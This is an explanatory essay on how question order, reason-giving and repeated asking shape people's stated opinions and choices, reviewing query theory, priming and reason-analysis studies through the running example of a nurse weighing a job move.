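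Smith also found that one set of questions could push different people in opposite directions. Some Americans answered questions about alienation, including whether the rich get richer and the poor get poorer, before saying how much confidence they had in major companies. Among people with middling alienation scores, 10 percent then expressed a great deal of confidence, compared with 33 percent when the question about companies came first. Among the least alienated, the share rose from 40 to 52 percent, although that comparison includes only 108 people. When shifts in both directions partly cancel out, the average change across the whole survey understates how many people the questions affected.

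### Priming or learning

In the experiments on President Carter's ratings, news stories about energy brought his overall ratings closer to his ratings on energy. These experiments are part of a large body of research on political priming. Researchers usually found that when the media or a campaign gave an issue more attention, people's views on that issue matched their opinion of a politician more closely. They took this to mean that people were giving the issue more weight when they judged the politician.

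Gabriel Lenz (2009), in *Learning and Opinion Change, Not Priming*, objected that the match could get closer for another reason. Suppose a voter likes a candidate and has no firm view on investing public pension money in the stock market. During the campaign she learns that the candidate supports it, and she adopts his position. Her view of the policy now matches her view of the candidate, but the policy has not influenced what she thinks of him.

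Interviewing the same people repeatedly can separate these explanations. If priming is at work, people's views from before the campaign should predict their choice of candidate better once the issue becomes prominent. Lenz used this test to reanalyse four supposed cases of priming and found little evidence of it. Instead, some people had learned where the parties or candidates stood and then often adopted the position of the side they preferred.

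Michael Tesler (2015) replied that the effect of attention depends on the kind of opinion. Party loyalty, religious commitment and feelings about social groups form early and change slowly, so attention to them mostly gives them more weight. Views on particular policies are less firm, so attention tends to change them. Tesler found support for this in a review of earlier studies and in five new cases.

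Lenz's objection is strong against studies that rely on a closer match between two opinions, especially when people have had weeks of news to learn from. It is much weaker against the abortion experiments, because they compared the answers of random groups within a single interview, and the questions about women's rights did not tell anyone what a party or candidate thought about abortion.

A brief effect on recall can have lasting consequences. Tourangeau and Rasinski note that once people have made a judgment, they tend to recall it and use it in later ones. By the weekend, the nurse may have forgotten her friend's question about her evenings but still remember that she said she would probably stay.

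## How the order of questions decides what is recalled

Asking the nurse about her evenings makes her friends easier to recall. It may also make the pay harder to recall, because remembering some things can interfere with remembering others, which psychologists call *output interference*. If this happens while people are making decisions, the considerations they recall could depend on whether "Why go?" or "Why stay?" is asked first.

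### How recall causes forgetting

Memory researchers can produce the effect with a list of words. In the standard experiment, which Michael Anderson, Robert Bjork and Elizabeth Bjork published in 1994, people learn the names of several fruits, several drinks and so on, and then practise recalling some of the fruits. When they later try to recall the whole list, they recall the practised fruits best. But the practice also causes *retrieval-induced forgetting* of the other fruits, which people recall less well than the drinks, although they practised neither.

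One explanation is that people suppress the names of competing fruits while they search for the right one, and the suppression lasts for a while. The words they have just recalled may also keep coming to mind and make the others harder to recall.

In 2007, Eric Johnson, Gerald Häubl and Anat Keinan proposed that much the same thing happens when people work out what they want. According to their *query theory*, people split a decision into simpler questions, or queries, which they silently ask themselves and answer from memory. The nurse might ask herself "Why should I stay?" and then "Why should I go?" People usually start with the case for the status quo. Output interference makes the second search less productive than the first, and the balance of what they recall shapes their preference.

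Invented figures show how much this could matter. Suppose the nurse has eight reasons for going and four for staying, so 67 percent of her pool favours the move. She recalls half of the relevant reasons when she answers the first question and a quarter when she answers the second. If she starts with reasons for going, she recalls four of those and one reason for staying, so 80 percent of her sample favours the move. If she starts with reasons for staying, she recalls two on each side, so the share falls to 50 percent.

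### Mugs and gift certificates

Johnson, Häubl and Keinan first used the theory to explain the *endowment effect*, in which people who own a mug typically want more money for it than other people would pay. They found that sellers first thought of reasons to value the mug, while buyers first thought of reasons not to. In a further experiment, they had people list their reasons in the opposite order, and the price gap shrank. Some later papers describe the gap as reduced and others as eliminated. Columbia Business School's *Query Theory and Aspect Listing*, a guide for researchers using the method, describes it as eliminated.

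Weber, Johnson and colleagues, in *Asymmetric Discounting in Intertemporal Choice* (2007), applied the theory to patience. They recruited 176 people online and told half of them that they might receive a $50 Amazon gift certificate that day, but could choose to wait three months for a larger one. They told the other half that they might receive a $75 certificate in three months, but could choose a smaller one that day. Both groups chose between less now and more later, but they started with different options. One participant actually received a certificate.

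People who started with the immediate certificate were less patient. Weber and colleagues measured this with a yearly discount factor:

discount factor = (amount today / equally attractive later amount)^(1 / years of delay)

The delay is a quarter of a year, so the power is 4. The factor was 0.34 for people who started with the immediate certificate and 0.57 for the others. The first group therefore valued $100 in three months at about $76 today, and the second group at about $87.

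Before choosing, people typed whatever they were thinking, and near the end of the survey they marked which option each thought favoured. In the group that started with the immediate certificate, 39 percent of thoughts favoured taking the money now, compared with 28 percent in the other group.

### Scoring which thoughts came first

To find out whether people also began with different thoughts, researchers use the *standardised median rank difference*. For the nurse, it would be:

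score = 2 × (median position of reasons to stay − median position of reasons to go) / number of reasons

Suppose she writes down five thoughts in this order: the pay, the night shifts, her mother, the ward manager, her friends. Her reasons to go are in positions 1, 2 and 4, with a median of 2, and her reasons to stay are in positions 3 and 5, with a median of 4. The score is 2 × (4 − 2) / 5, or 0.8. It would be 1 if all her reasons to go came first and −1 if they all came last.

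A score near 0 means neither side came clearly first, but short lists can be misleading. If she wrote only four thoughts and alternated between the sides, starting with a reason to go, she would score 0.5.

In the gift certificate experiment, a positive score meant reasons for taking the money now came first. The average was 0.22 for people who started with the immediate certificate and −0.18 for people who started with the later one. Query theory predicts a difference in this direction, but both averages are fairly close to 0, so many people must have mixed their reasons or given reasons for the other option first.

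These results don't show that the order of people's thoughts affected their choices, because someone who already wanted the money now might have listed reasons for that first. So in a second experiment, with 112 people, Weber and colleagues set the order themselves. Half the participants first listed reasons for the option they had started with, as people tend to do anyway, and the other half first listed reasons for the alternative. The table shows the resulting discount factors as the value people put on $100 in three months.

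| Option people started with | Reasons for that option first | Reasons for the alternative first |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate today | $73 | $80 |
| Certificate in three months | $89 | $83 |

Reversing the order cut the gap from about $16 to $3. The remaining gap was not statistically significant, but only about 60 people listed their reasons in the reversed order, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference. The gap also did not reverse, as it might have if only order mattered. Weber and colleagues suggest that people may have silently considered their starting option first, whatever the instructions. Hardisty and Weber (2011) extended the experiment to losses in *Asymmetric Discounting of Gains and Losses* and again found that the reversed order removed the difference between delaying and speeding up an outcome.

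### Did the other reasons become harder to recall?

People might list fewer reasons for the second side because they are tired or think they have written enough, so Weber and colleagues looked for more direct evidence of interference in a third experiment. In it, 89 people made the same kind of choice about gift certificates. About half then read 20 short thoughts and pressed a key to show whether each came from someone making a similar decision.

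Participants who had started with the immediate certificate were quicker to recognise thoughts such as "waiting is bad", while those who had started with the later one were quicker with thoughts such as "good things come to those who wait". Nobody had to produce or defend a reason, so laziness and self-justification are less likely explanations.

But everyone had already chosen a certificate by then, and choosing one may itself make the reasons for it easier to recognise. The result also doesn't show that any thoughts became harder to recall than they would otherwise have been, because priming the first side would make its thoughts quicker to recognise even if it didn't affect the others. Weber and colleagues also mention that people may find it difficult to switch between tasks. The experiment is better evidence that starting points affect which reasons are accessible than that they suppress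 the other reasons.

### A tax or an offset

When a decision has no status quo, query theorists expect people to begin with whichever option sounds more attractive, so an option's name could determine which one they consider first.

Hardisty, Johnson and Weber tested this in 2010 by asking Americans to choose between two airline tickets that were identical except that one cost slightly more because it included a charge to fund carbon dioxide reduction. They called the charge a "carbon offset" for some people and a "carbon tax" for others. Among Republicans, 58 percent chose the more expensive ticket when the charge was called an offset, and 26 percent when it was called a tax. Among independents, 63 percent chose it with the offset label and 37 percent with the tax label. The label made little difference among Democrats, at 64 and 62 percent.

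People's thoughts followed a similar pattern. With the "tax" label, Republicans tended to start with reasons for the cheaper ticket and Democrats with reasons for the more expensive one. With the "offset" label, the parties did not reliably differ. The order and balance of people's thoughts together accounted for roughly half the variation in their choices.

In a follow-up with 316 people, the researchers told participants which side to give reasons for first. When people followed the order that had come naturally to most of their party, Republicans again chose the taxed ticket less often than Democrats. When they followed the opposite order, the difference between the parties was no longer significant.

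However, only 46 percent of the Republicans asked to start with reasons for paying a carbon tax did so, and many of the rest began by arguing against it. The main analysis left out people who did not follow the instruction. The Republicans who remained were probably those who minded the tax least, so the difference between the parties would have shrunk even if order had no effect.

### Whether order changes choices or only the reasons people list

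Leaving people out is less concerning if researchers assign many people to each order and see similar results more than once. Wall, Crookes and colleagues (2020) did this in *Risky choice frames shift the structure and emotional valence of internal arguments*, using a well-known puzzle about a disease that will kill 720 people. People choose between two programmes. One is certain to save 240 people, and the other has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. People tend to prefer the certain programme when they read that 240 "will be saved", but not when they read that 480 "will die", although the outcomes are identical.

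In a first study, people who read about lives saved tended to list reasons for the certain programme earlier. The researchers then told 584 people which programme to argue for first. When people argued first for the certain programme after reading "saved", and first for the other programme after reading "die", the odds of choosing the certain programme were almost six times as high with "saved" as with "die". When the order was reversed, the odds were only twice as high.

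Wall and colleagues repeated the experiment with 593 more people and a more upsetting story about Ebola threatening children, with photographs of either a recovering child or a coffin. This time, the odds were about five times as high in the usual order and slightly less than twice as high in the reverse order.

The wording of the problem was the same in both orders, so these experiments are good evidence that order can change what people choose as well as what they write down. They are also evidence that order is not the whole explanation, because the wording still made a clear difference after people had considered the options in the opposite order. Some people may also have taken the instruction to start with one programme as a hint that the researchers preferred it.

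In the first gift certificate study, the thoughts people listed explain even less of the effect. When Weber and colleagues allowed for the order and balance of the thoughts, the estimated effect of the starting point fell by about a quarter, from 0.34 to 0.26. If the theory is right, people did not list most of the relevant thoughts. Otherwise, something besides the thoughts must have made them impatient.

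Johnson and Weber co-wrote the disease study, but other groups have also tested the theory. Pogacar, Brigden and colleagues (2023), in *The reference dependence roots of inaction inertia*, asked 831 students how likely they would be to buy an amusement park pass for $90 instead of the usual $100. Students who read that they had missed a chance to buy it for $40 were less interested than the rest. They also had more critical thoughts about the $90 offer, and tended to have them earlier than the other students did.

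Pogacar and colleagues measured the order of thoughts but did not control it, so not wanting the pass could have caused the critical thoughts. Some students listed their thoughts before saying how likely they were to buy the pass and others did so afterwards, but this made no significant difference to how likely they said they were to buy it. Asking people what is on their minds, without telling them where to begin, may therefore do little to change their decisions.

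### Voters who see only one side

Spälti, Brandt and Zeelenberg (2017), in *Memory retrieval processes help explain the incumbency advantage*, described two candidates for mayor and varied which one was in office. The 256 Americans in their first experiment preferred whichever candidate was the incumbent, and tended to give reasons for him first.

In a third experiment, with 713 people, some of the descriptions also said that one candidate supported abortion access and the other wanted to make it easier to carry a concealed gun. When the incumbent's politics were opposed to their own, people preferred the challenger and started with reasons for the challenger. Spälti and colleagues conclude that people begin with the most salient option, and that a candidate's politics can be more salient than incumbency. But people might equally have picked a favourite as soon as they read about abortion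 or guns, and then explained why.

The rank-difference score cannot settle this, partly because it contains no information about order for people who give reasons for only one candidate. Spälti and colleagues gave these people a score of 1 or −1, the same as someone who lists every reason for one candidate before any reason for the other. In the third experiment, all but 31 people scored exactly 1 or −1. People listed only about three reasons each, and the spread of the results in the first experiment implies that at least two-thirds gave reasons for just one candidate.

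Output interference may not explain these one-sided lists either. Like the schoolteacher, who mentioned school funding in one interview and big government in the next, many voters may never have reached a second query, perhaps because the first few reasons seemed sufficient.

### Two reasons for each side

An assistant could try to be fair by asking the nurse for the same number of reasons on each side. In their second experiment, Spälti and colleagues asked people for two reasons to support each candidate and varied only which candidate came first. Another group listed their thoughts freely. The table gives the incumbent's advantage in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's preferences varied.

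| How people listed reasons | Incumbent's advantage |
|---|---|
| Two for the incumbent, then two for the challenger | 1.48 |
| Freely | 0.75 |
| Two for the challenger, then two for the incumbent | 0.49 |

The incumbent's advantage was three times as large when people argued for him first, even though they gave two reasons for each candidate either way. The true difference is probably smaller, because Spälti and colleagues left out 100 people who ignored the instructions, more than a quarter of those who received them. If some ignored the instructions because they found it hard to start with a candidate they disliked, leaving them out would exaggerate the incumbent's advantage in the first row and understate it in the last.

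Even when everyone has to give the same number of reasons, output interference could affect which ones they give. Suppose the nurse adds packing (−1) to her earlier ratings of the pay (+3), the night shifts (+2), escaping her manager (+1), her mother (−3) and her friends (−2). Suppose also that she doesn't think of the strongest reason on whichever side she is asked about second. If the assistant asks first about going, she lists the pay and the night shifts, then her friends and the packing, and her average is +0.5. If it asks first about staying, she lists her mother and her friends, then the night shifts and escaping her manager, and her average is −0.5.

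Order could also matter without affecting recall. People may give more weight to the first reasons they list, or the first two may create a leaning that affects how they judge the rest. After writing about the pay and the night shifts, the nurse might decide that her friends could always visit. Wall and colleagues found that order had no significant effect on how positive or negative people's arguments about one programme were compared with the other. This is slight evidence against the idea that the second side gets weaker reasons, but a computer scored the emotional tone of the words, and an argument can be strong even if its wording is unemotional.

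In the mayor and disease experiments, the first side did better, even though the thoughts about the second side were more recent and so ought to have been easier to recall. Perhaps a few minutes is too short for people to forget what they wrote first, so recency makes little difference. Recency might matter more for the nurse if she answered one question on Monday and the other on Friday.

She also knows far more about her own life than the voters knew about two unfamiliar candidates in a city few of them knew well, so she has more considerations that could interfere with each other, but perhaps also a firmer preference. Query theory makes no direct prediction when people have all the relevant facts in front of them, since they don't need to search their memories. If the nurse has a written list of all twelve considerations in front of her, which question the assistant asks first should matter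 less, though it could still affect how she weighs them.

If she relies on memory, asking for equal numbers of reasons is also a problem, because two reasons on each side do not reflect a pool of eight for going and four for staying. Randomising which side comes first would balance order effects across many users, but each nurse would still answer in only one order.

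## Whether thinking of more reasons improves the answer

Which side the nurse considers first matters less if she recalls nearly everything she knows about the move. In the sampling models, her answer is unreliable because it rests on a few considerations, so recalling more should bring it closer to the balance of all the considerations she holds. People who stop and think before answering should therefore give steadier answers that fit better with their general outlook. Zaller and Feldman included the stop-and-think probe in their 1987 interviews to test this.

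### The stop-and-think test

To measure people's general outlook, Zaller and Feldman combined 14 questions about individualism and equality with two about how liberal or conservative people considered themselves. They then estimated how closely this ideology score matched people's answers on policy:

policy answer = b₀ + (b₁ × probe) + (b₂ × ideology) + (b₃ × probe × ideology)

Here probe is 0 for the retrospective group, who answered first and explained afterwards, and 1 for the stop-and-think group. So b₂ measures how strongly ideology is linked to answers in the retrospective group, and b₃ measures how much stopping to think adds to that link.

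Among the best-informed 40 percent of people, b₂ and b₃ were both 0.62, so the link was twice as strong in the stop-and-think group. The increase was statistically significant when Zaller and Feldman combined all three policy questions, but for only one of the three when they tested each separately. Among the least-informed 40 percent, the link was weaker in the stop-and-think group (0.65 against 0.89), but that difference could easily be due to chance.

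But the well-informed people may not have drawn a more representative sample. Michael Milburn found in 1987 that asking people what they associate with liberals or conservatives made their later answers more ideologically consistent if they already leaned one way. The stop-and-think probe on jobs had people say what came to mind about "letting each person get ahead on their own", which is very close to the individualism in the ideology score. The probe could have strengthened the link by bringing ideological considerations to mind at the expense of others.

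Zaller and Feldman's second test was whether people gave the same answers a month later. The table shows the test-retest correlations, with the retrospective group first and the stop-and-think group second.

| Political awareness | Job guarantees | Government services | Aid to Black Americans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.68, 0.45 | 0.56, 0.43 | 0.79, 0.53 |
| Middle | 0.64, 0.41 | 0.48, 0.38 | 0.81, 0.51 |
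| High | 0.70, 0.55 | 0.61, 0.58 | 0.70, 0.86 |

The second figure is lower than the first in eight of the nine pairs, the opposite of what was predicted. Well-informed people's answers were, on average, about equally stable in both groups, while everyone else's were less stable in the group that stopped to think.

However, the two groups were not really comparable. The retrospective version of each question let people say they had no interest in the issue, and the stop-and-think version did not. Among people with low awareness, 38 percent of the retrospective group gave no opinion, compared with 4 percent of the stop-and-think group. In the best-informed fifth, the figures were 16 and 3 percent. The retrospective group had therefore lost many of the people who cared least and whose answers were probably the least stable.

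A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose the extra 34 percent of low-awareness people who answered in the stop-and-think group did so at random, and the rest were as consistent as the retrospective group. The correlation on job guarantees would be 0.68 among 62 of every 96 people answering and zero among the other 34. If both kinds of people split between the two sides in similar proportions, the overall correlation would be about 0.44. The actual figure was 0.45. The same calculation gives 0.36 for government services, where the actual figure was 0.43, and 0.51 for aid to Black Americans, where it was 0.53.

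So the missing option could explain the whole drop among the least informed, even if stopping to think did them no harm. But this is an extreme case. People with little interest in an issue may still lean one way, and some of the drop may be real.

The test also had little chance of detecting a benefit. In the earlier example of nurses with similar job offers, the extra thoughts from the probe raised the expected correlation only from 0.42 to 0.48. A survey would need about 2,800 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference, but the groups in the table had between 29 and 62. The variances in that example were invented, but the probe added less than one remark per question, so any realistic gain would have been small.

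Zaller and Feldman marked the prediction "Not confirmed", the only one of their 17 predictions with that label. They were more confident in the stronger link to ideology among the well informed, because the missing option should have weakened it. But they thought that stopping to think might really have made less-informed people's answers worse, because the psychologist Timothy Wilson had found something similar in experiments.

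### Jams and posters

The best known of these experiments is in *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991). Forty-nine students tasted and rated five strawberry jams that experts had already rated. Before rating them, half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, and the other half wrote about why they had chosen their main subject at university. The ratings of the students who had analysed their reasons for liking or disliking the jams correlated at 0.11 with the experts' ratings, compared with 0.55 for the other group.

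Wilson and Schooler then asked 243 students to choose university courses. Some first analysed their reasons, others rated every feature of every course, and the rest did neither. The first two groups' choices matched expert opinion, which here meant student evaluations of the courses, less well than the third group's did. Wilson and Schooler thought that analysing reasons drew attention to the wrong features, while rating everything made the courses seem more alike.

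That second result fits poorly with the idea that a fuller sample gives a better answer, since students who rated every feature had a very full sample. Rating each feature in turn may have led them to give trivial features too much weight.

But a student who likes a jam that experts dislike has not made a mistake. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, used the better standard of whether people were still happy with their choice a few weeks later. They showed 43 women at the University of Virginia five posters: a Monet, a Van Gogh, a cartoon of animals in a hot-air balloon, and two photographs of cats with captions such as "Gimme a Break". About half the women wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, and the others wrote about their studies and career plans. All the women then rated the posters and, to their surprise,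 could choose one to take home.

Of the 21 women who had not analysed their reasons, 20 chose the Monet or the Van Gogh, compared with only 14 of the 22 who had. The balloon cartoon showed the largest increase in ratings, averaging 6.17 out of 9 among women who had analysed their reasons and 3.88 among those who had not.

An experimenter phoned the women about 25 days later and reached 40 of them. She asked whether they still had the poster, had hung it up and planned to keep it. She also asked how much they liked it and what they would sell it for. The women who had analysed their reasons were about half a standard deviation less satisfied.

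### Reasons that are easy to put into words

Wilson and colleagues explain these results by arguing that people can put only some of the reasons for their preferences into words. Someone may enjoy a Monet without knowing why. When she has to explain herself, she thinks that a haystack is a dull subject and that some of the colours are unpleasant, so she decides that she doesn't like the painting much. A few weeks later she has forgotten those reasons and likes it again. In sampling terms, people who are asked for reasons over-sample thoughts that are easy to express and under-sample feelings.

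The reasons the women wrote down fit this account. On average, they gave 1.95 reasons for liking each humorous poster and 0.92 for disliking it, compared with 1.59 and 1.20 for each painting. Their reasons therefore favored the humorous posters, although the women who wrote no reasons greatly preferred the paintings. The average correlation between the opinion their reasons implied and the rating they gave was 0.93.

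The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, an article drawn from a book by psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks, gives two other possible explanations for the jam results. The students may have wanted their ratings to look consistent with the reasons they had just written. Most of them also tasted all five jams before explaining any of their reactions, so they may have confused or forgotten the tastes. In an early version, five students gave their reasons straight after tasting each jam and agreed more closely with the experts, but five people are too few to tell us much.

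Neither explanation works as well for the posters. The experimenter told the women they would not hand in their reasons, and she threw the sheets away before they rated anything. They rated the posters anonymously and chose their posters alone, though some may still have wanted to see themselves as consistent. They also wrote their reasons while sitting in front of the posters, so they had little to forget.

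Wilson and colleagues found that analysing reasons had neither put the women off posters nor blurred their preferences. At the time, women who had analysed their reasons liked the poster they chose at least as much as the others liked theirs, and their ratings of the five posters were about as spread out.

Women who analysed their reasons and still chose a painting scored −0.10 on the standardised measure of satisfaction, compared with 0.23 for women who chose a painting without analysing their reasons. We would not expect this difference if analysing reasons reduced satisfaction only by leading women to choose a cat. Some may have picked the wrong painting, but the exercise may also have made people less satisfied largely regardless of which poster they chose. People also tire of humorous posters faster than of paintings, so perhaps anyone who took home a cat would have become less satisfied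 with it. Only one woman in the comparison group chose a cat, so we cannot tell from this experiment.

The evidence that the women under-sampled their feelings is also indirect. About 22 percent of their reasons mentioned feelings or memories, such as a sense of calm, and no one recorded what the other women were thinking when they chose. The experiment is good evidence that writing down reasons can lead to a worse choice, but weaker evidence about why.

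Jamin Halberstadt and Gary Levine found a similar effect in 1999 using an objective measure of accuracy. They asked self-described basketball experts to predict the results of upcoming games, and those who first analysed their reasons picked fewer winners than those who did not.

### When thinking makes views more extreme

People can also change their views just by thinking, without anyone asking them for reasons. In the 1970s, Abraham Tesser and his colleagues had students listen to a recording of a supposed partner who seemed either likeable or unpleasant. Some students then spent a few minutes thinking about the partner, while others did a distracting task. Those who had time to think liked the likeable partner more, and the unpleasant one less, than the distracted students did.

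Larger random samples should instead make people's answers vary less. In the nurses example, the variance of the answers falls from 3 to 1.5 when each nurse recalls eight considerations instead of two, because lucky and unlucky draws increasingly cancel out. *Does Reason Giving Affect Political Attitudes* likewise predicts that opinions might become less polarised if people look more deeply into their reasons.

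Tesser's explanation was that people's existing view of something guides which thoughts they have about it, and that they reinterpret thoughts that don't fit. A student who dislikes his partner may remember a pause in the recording and decide it was rude. The effect was stronger on familiar subjects. In one experiment, thinking made men's ratings of football tackles and women's ratings of fashions more extreme. It had less effect when each group judged the other subject.

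Simple averaging does not easily explain this. Another mild advantage, like the decent canteen, would lower the nurse's average. Her view becomes more extreme only if she adds up her reasons, drops opposing ones, or comes to see the reasons she already has as stronger.

The course experiment also suggests that the form of the exercise matters. Students who had to rate every feature formed more moderate opinions, while Tesser's students were free to think in one direction and became more extreme. If the nurse spends a long evening thinking about the job, she may become very sure of whatever she was already inclined to do at dinner.

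### When reasons are hard to find

Asking for a long list of reasons can lower a person's confidence in their answer. In 1991, Norbert Schwarz and his colleagues asked people to recall either six or twelve occasions when they had been assertive. Those who recalled twelve rated themselves as less assertive, although they had more examples in mind. Most people can easily think of six examples but struggle to think of twelve, and participants apparently took the difficulty as a sign that they were not very assertive. In a further experiment, people stopped treating the difficulty as informative when they were given reason to think that background music was affecting their recall.

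In 1999, Geoffrey Haddock and colleagues reported a similar effect on people's confidence in their opinions about doctor-assisted suicide. People who had to find many arguments for their own position became less sure of it than people who had to find only a few. In another study, a university instructor asked half of 64 students for two ways to improve the teaching and the other half for ten. The students asked for ten rated the course more highly.

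The effect is probably smaller than the early experiments suggested. Evan Weingarten and Wesley Hutchinson combined 263 studies in 2018 and found that allowing for publication bias reduced the effect by up to a third. The feeling of ease accounted for only about a third to a half of the effect. People asked for many reasons may also start listing weak ones, which would lower a simple average of their reasons however easy the search felt.

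This makes it harder for an assistant to ask for reasons fairly. If it tried to match the nurse's pool by asking for eight reasons to go and four to stay, she might struggle to find the last few reasons to go and conclude that the case for moving was weak. Asking for as many reasons as she can think of would at least avoid setting a target.

### When extra thought helps

Knowing the subject seems to offer some protection. In the poster experiment, women who had taken few art courses scored −0.54 on later satisfaction if they had analysed their reasons and 0.21 if they had not. For women who had taken more, the figures were −0.02 and 0.14. The more experienced women's reasons for liking or disliking the paintings were also more consistent, so whichever ones came to mind implied much the same opinion. But this comparison covered only 33 women, and the difference between the two gaps was not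 statistically significant. The basketball predictions are also a reason for caution, since the people who made them considered themselves experts. Knowledge may not help much if it lets people find plausible arguments for any result, and Tesser's experiments suggest that knowledge can make people exaggerate a view they already hold.

The type of decision probably matters more. Wilson and colleagues point out that people can easily say why they like a can opener, and the reasons they give are probably the real ones. The nurse can explain her views on the pay and the night shifts just as easily, but she may find it much harder to say why she feels at home where she lives. A list of reasons could therefore serve her well when she considers the pay and the shifts, but badly when she considers her attachment to home.

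*The Devil Is in the Deliberation* (Nordgren and Dijksterhuis, 2009) reports five experiments in which people who deliberated were less consistent in their preferences. According to Kellogg Insight (2010), deliberation made no difference when there was little information to consider, but when the information was complex, people who deliberated weighed it differently from one time to the next. Nordgren advises narrowing the choice by criteria such as location and price, and then trusting first impressions.

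The evidence does not fully support that advice, because consistent answers may not be accurate. Someone who deliberates might recall different considerations each time and so give answers that are less consistent but closer to the true balance of their considerations. The evidence that people decide better when they stop thinking is also weak. In one early experiment by Dijksterhuis and his colleagues, 60 percent of people picked the best of four cars after solving anagrams, compared with 25 percent after deliberating. *On making the right choice* repeated the comparison with 399 people, under conditions chosen to favour distraction, and found no advantage for it. Earlier positive results had come mostly from small studies. The people deliberating in such experiments also had to rely on memory, because they could not look at the facts again.

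The wording of a prompt can change what extra thought does. Wilson and colleagues cite experiments in which people concentrated on how they felt about something without trying to explain it, and this did not disrupt their attitudes in the same way. PsyPost's *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* describes three experiments in which thinking about reasons made people more likely to oppose harmful actions and to support actions that prevent harm. Thinking about intuitions, tested in one of the experiments, had no similar effect. Whether thinking about reasons led to better judgments depends on how much weight moral rules deserve, but the two prompts were clearly not interchangeable. Zaller and Feldman similarly suggested after their own test that a prompt closer to how people naturally think might still produce the steadier answers they had expected.

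In 1772 the scientist Joseph Priestley faced a choice much like the nurse's. Lord Shelburne had offered him a well-paid post as a librarian, but he would have to leave a comfortable and productive life in Leeds. Benjamin Franklin advised him to divide a sheet of paper into two columns, note reasons for and against as they occurred to him over three or four days, and judge only when he could see them all together. Writing the reasons down keeps the early ones from being forgotten before the decision. The nurse's sheet would probably include the pay, the night shifts and the rent. She would have to make a point of adding how she felt when she walked around the new city, even if she couldn't say why.

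## Whether asking again gives a more representative sample

The nurse could ask herself about the job every evening for two weeks, spreading her thinking over several days as Franklin advised Priestley to do. If each evening brings up a few more of her twelve considerations, her fourteen answers together should match her pool better than any single answer does. How much better depends on whether the evenings are independent and which pool we want the answers to match.

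### Representative of what?

At least three pools could serve as the standard, and they can support different decisions. Suppose the nurse would learn from a week at the new hospital that three of her reasons for going are mistaken, and would find one new reason for staying. Suppose also that she thinks only the pay, her mother and her friends should count, because her manager may leave soon anyway and she would be embarrassed to choose a city to avoid packing.

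| Pool | Reasons to go | Reasons to stay | Share for going |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything she now remembers | 8 | 4 | 67 percent |
| What she would think relevant after a week there | 5 | 5 | 50 percent |
| What she endorses as important | 1 | 2 | 33 percent |

If she thinks of the pay, the manager and her mother tonight, her sample has two reasons for going and one for staying. That sample matches her memory exactly, but it favours the move too much by either of the other standards.

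Koriat and Adiv (2011), in *The Construction of Attitudinal Judgments*, use the first standard, defining a person's underlying attitude by everything relevant in the person's memory at the time. This suits psychologists who want to predict what someone will say next, but one of their examples suggests why a person might want a stricter standard. Someone who remembers terrorist attacks whenever he thinks about Muslims may become surer of his hostility each time, although the memories prove nothing about Muslims in general. His answer could perfectly represent what is in his memory even if he would reject it after examining it.

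Asking the nurse again mainly helps with the first standard. She can't learn what the new ward is like from being asked again. It might prompt her to think about which reasons ought to count, but her judgment on that could waver too, as Vincent Sartori's did when he tried to decide how much productivity mattered.

### What repetition cancels and what it leaves

Suppose the nurse rates the move each evening, and that each rating typically misses the true balance of her pool by about one point because of what happens to come to mind. Averaging several ratings should cancel some of these errors:

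variance of the average = (s²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)c)

Here n is the number of ratings, s² is the variance of one rating around her true balance, and c is the correlation between the errors on any two evenings. If her thoughts on different evenings are unrelated, c is 0 and the variance of the average rating is s²/n. But c will be higher if she always asks herself after a hard shift, or if she recalls some of the same considerations each time.

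With c = 0.5, ten ratings are equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 1.8, independent ones. Even a thousand would be equivalent to slightly less than two, because the variance of the average never falls below c × s². The table shows the typical error of the average, in points. In the last column the ratings are independent, but each is also a full point too low, perhaps because she always does the exercise just after phoning her mother.

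| Ratings averaged | Independent | Correlated (c = 0.5) | Independent, but all a point too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.82 | 1.15 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.74 | 1.05 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.71 | 1.00 |

The nurse could not detect either problem from her ratings, because an error they all share does not make them differ from one another. Someone who treated ten correlated ratings as independent would expect their average to be off by about 0.22 points, but the typical error is 0.74.

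Some errors shared by a person's repeated answers may come from the way people form judgments. In *A unified explanation of variability and bias in human probability judgments*, Sundh, Zhu and colleagues analysed four experiments in which people judged the same probabilities three times, such as the chance of a certain kind of weather on a random day in England. The answers varied about as much as they would if people based each one on three to seven remembered or imagined instances. People also seemed to shift each answer towards 50 percent, which is a sensible adjustment for so small a sample. Averaging many answers removes the variation caused by which instances come to mind, but not this shift. By estimates from one experiment, someone whose memories imply a 90 percent chance would give answers averaging about 84 percent, however often a researcher asked.

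### Seven rounds of the same questions

Koriat and Adiv tested a sampling model by repeatedly asking people for the same opinions. In the model, each consideration is a vote for or against. A person recalls considerations one at a time, stops after three in a row agree or after seven in total, and answers with the majority. If 70 percent of the considerations in someone's pool favor one side, the model predicts that they will give that side's answer 86 percent of the time. If 55 percent do, it predicts 60 percent. The nurse, with eight considerations for and four against, would say yes about 82 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent if she answered from a single consideration.

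In the model, people also feel surer when the votes agree, and they take longer when they have to recall more considerations. When a sample's majority differs from the pool's, it is usually a narrow majority. If 70 percent of the pool favors one side, seven random considerations have a 33 percent chance of including six or seven from that side, but only a 0.4 percent chance of including six or seven from the other. So people should give answers that are unusual for them more slowly and with less confidence.

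In the experiment, 41 psychology students at the University of Haifa said yes or no to each of 50 controversial topics, such as the death penalty and legalised abortion, and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. They went through the list three times on one day and four times on the next, with unrelated questionnaires in between. Koriat and Adiv later dropped two topics that several students had found unclear.

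On average, the students repeated their first answer 94 percent of the time. When a student's answers varied, the results fitted the model. Average confidence was 60 for the student's usual answer and 45 for the unusual one, and the unusual answer took 3.5 seconds, compared with 2.3 for the usual one.

### A stable pool or a good memory?

If every answer were a fresh sample, the model could produce 94 percent repetition from pools that were about 82 percent one-sided on every subject. Students could easily have such lopsided views on the death penalty, but they could also have remembered what they said less than an hour earlier.

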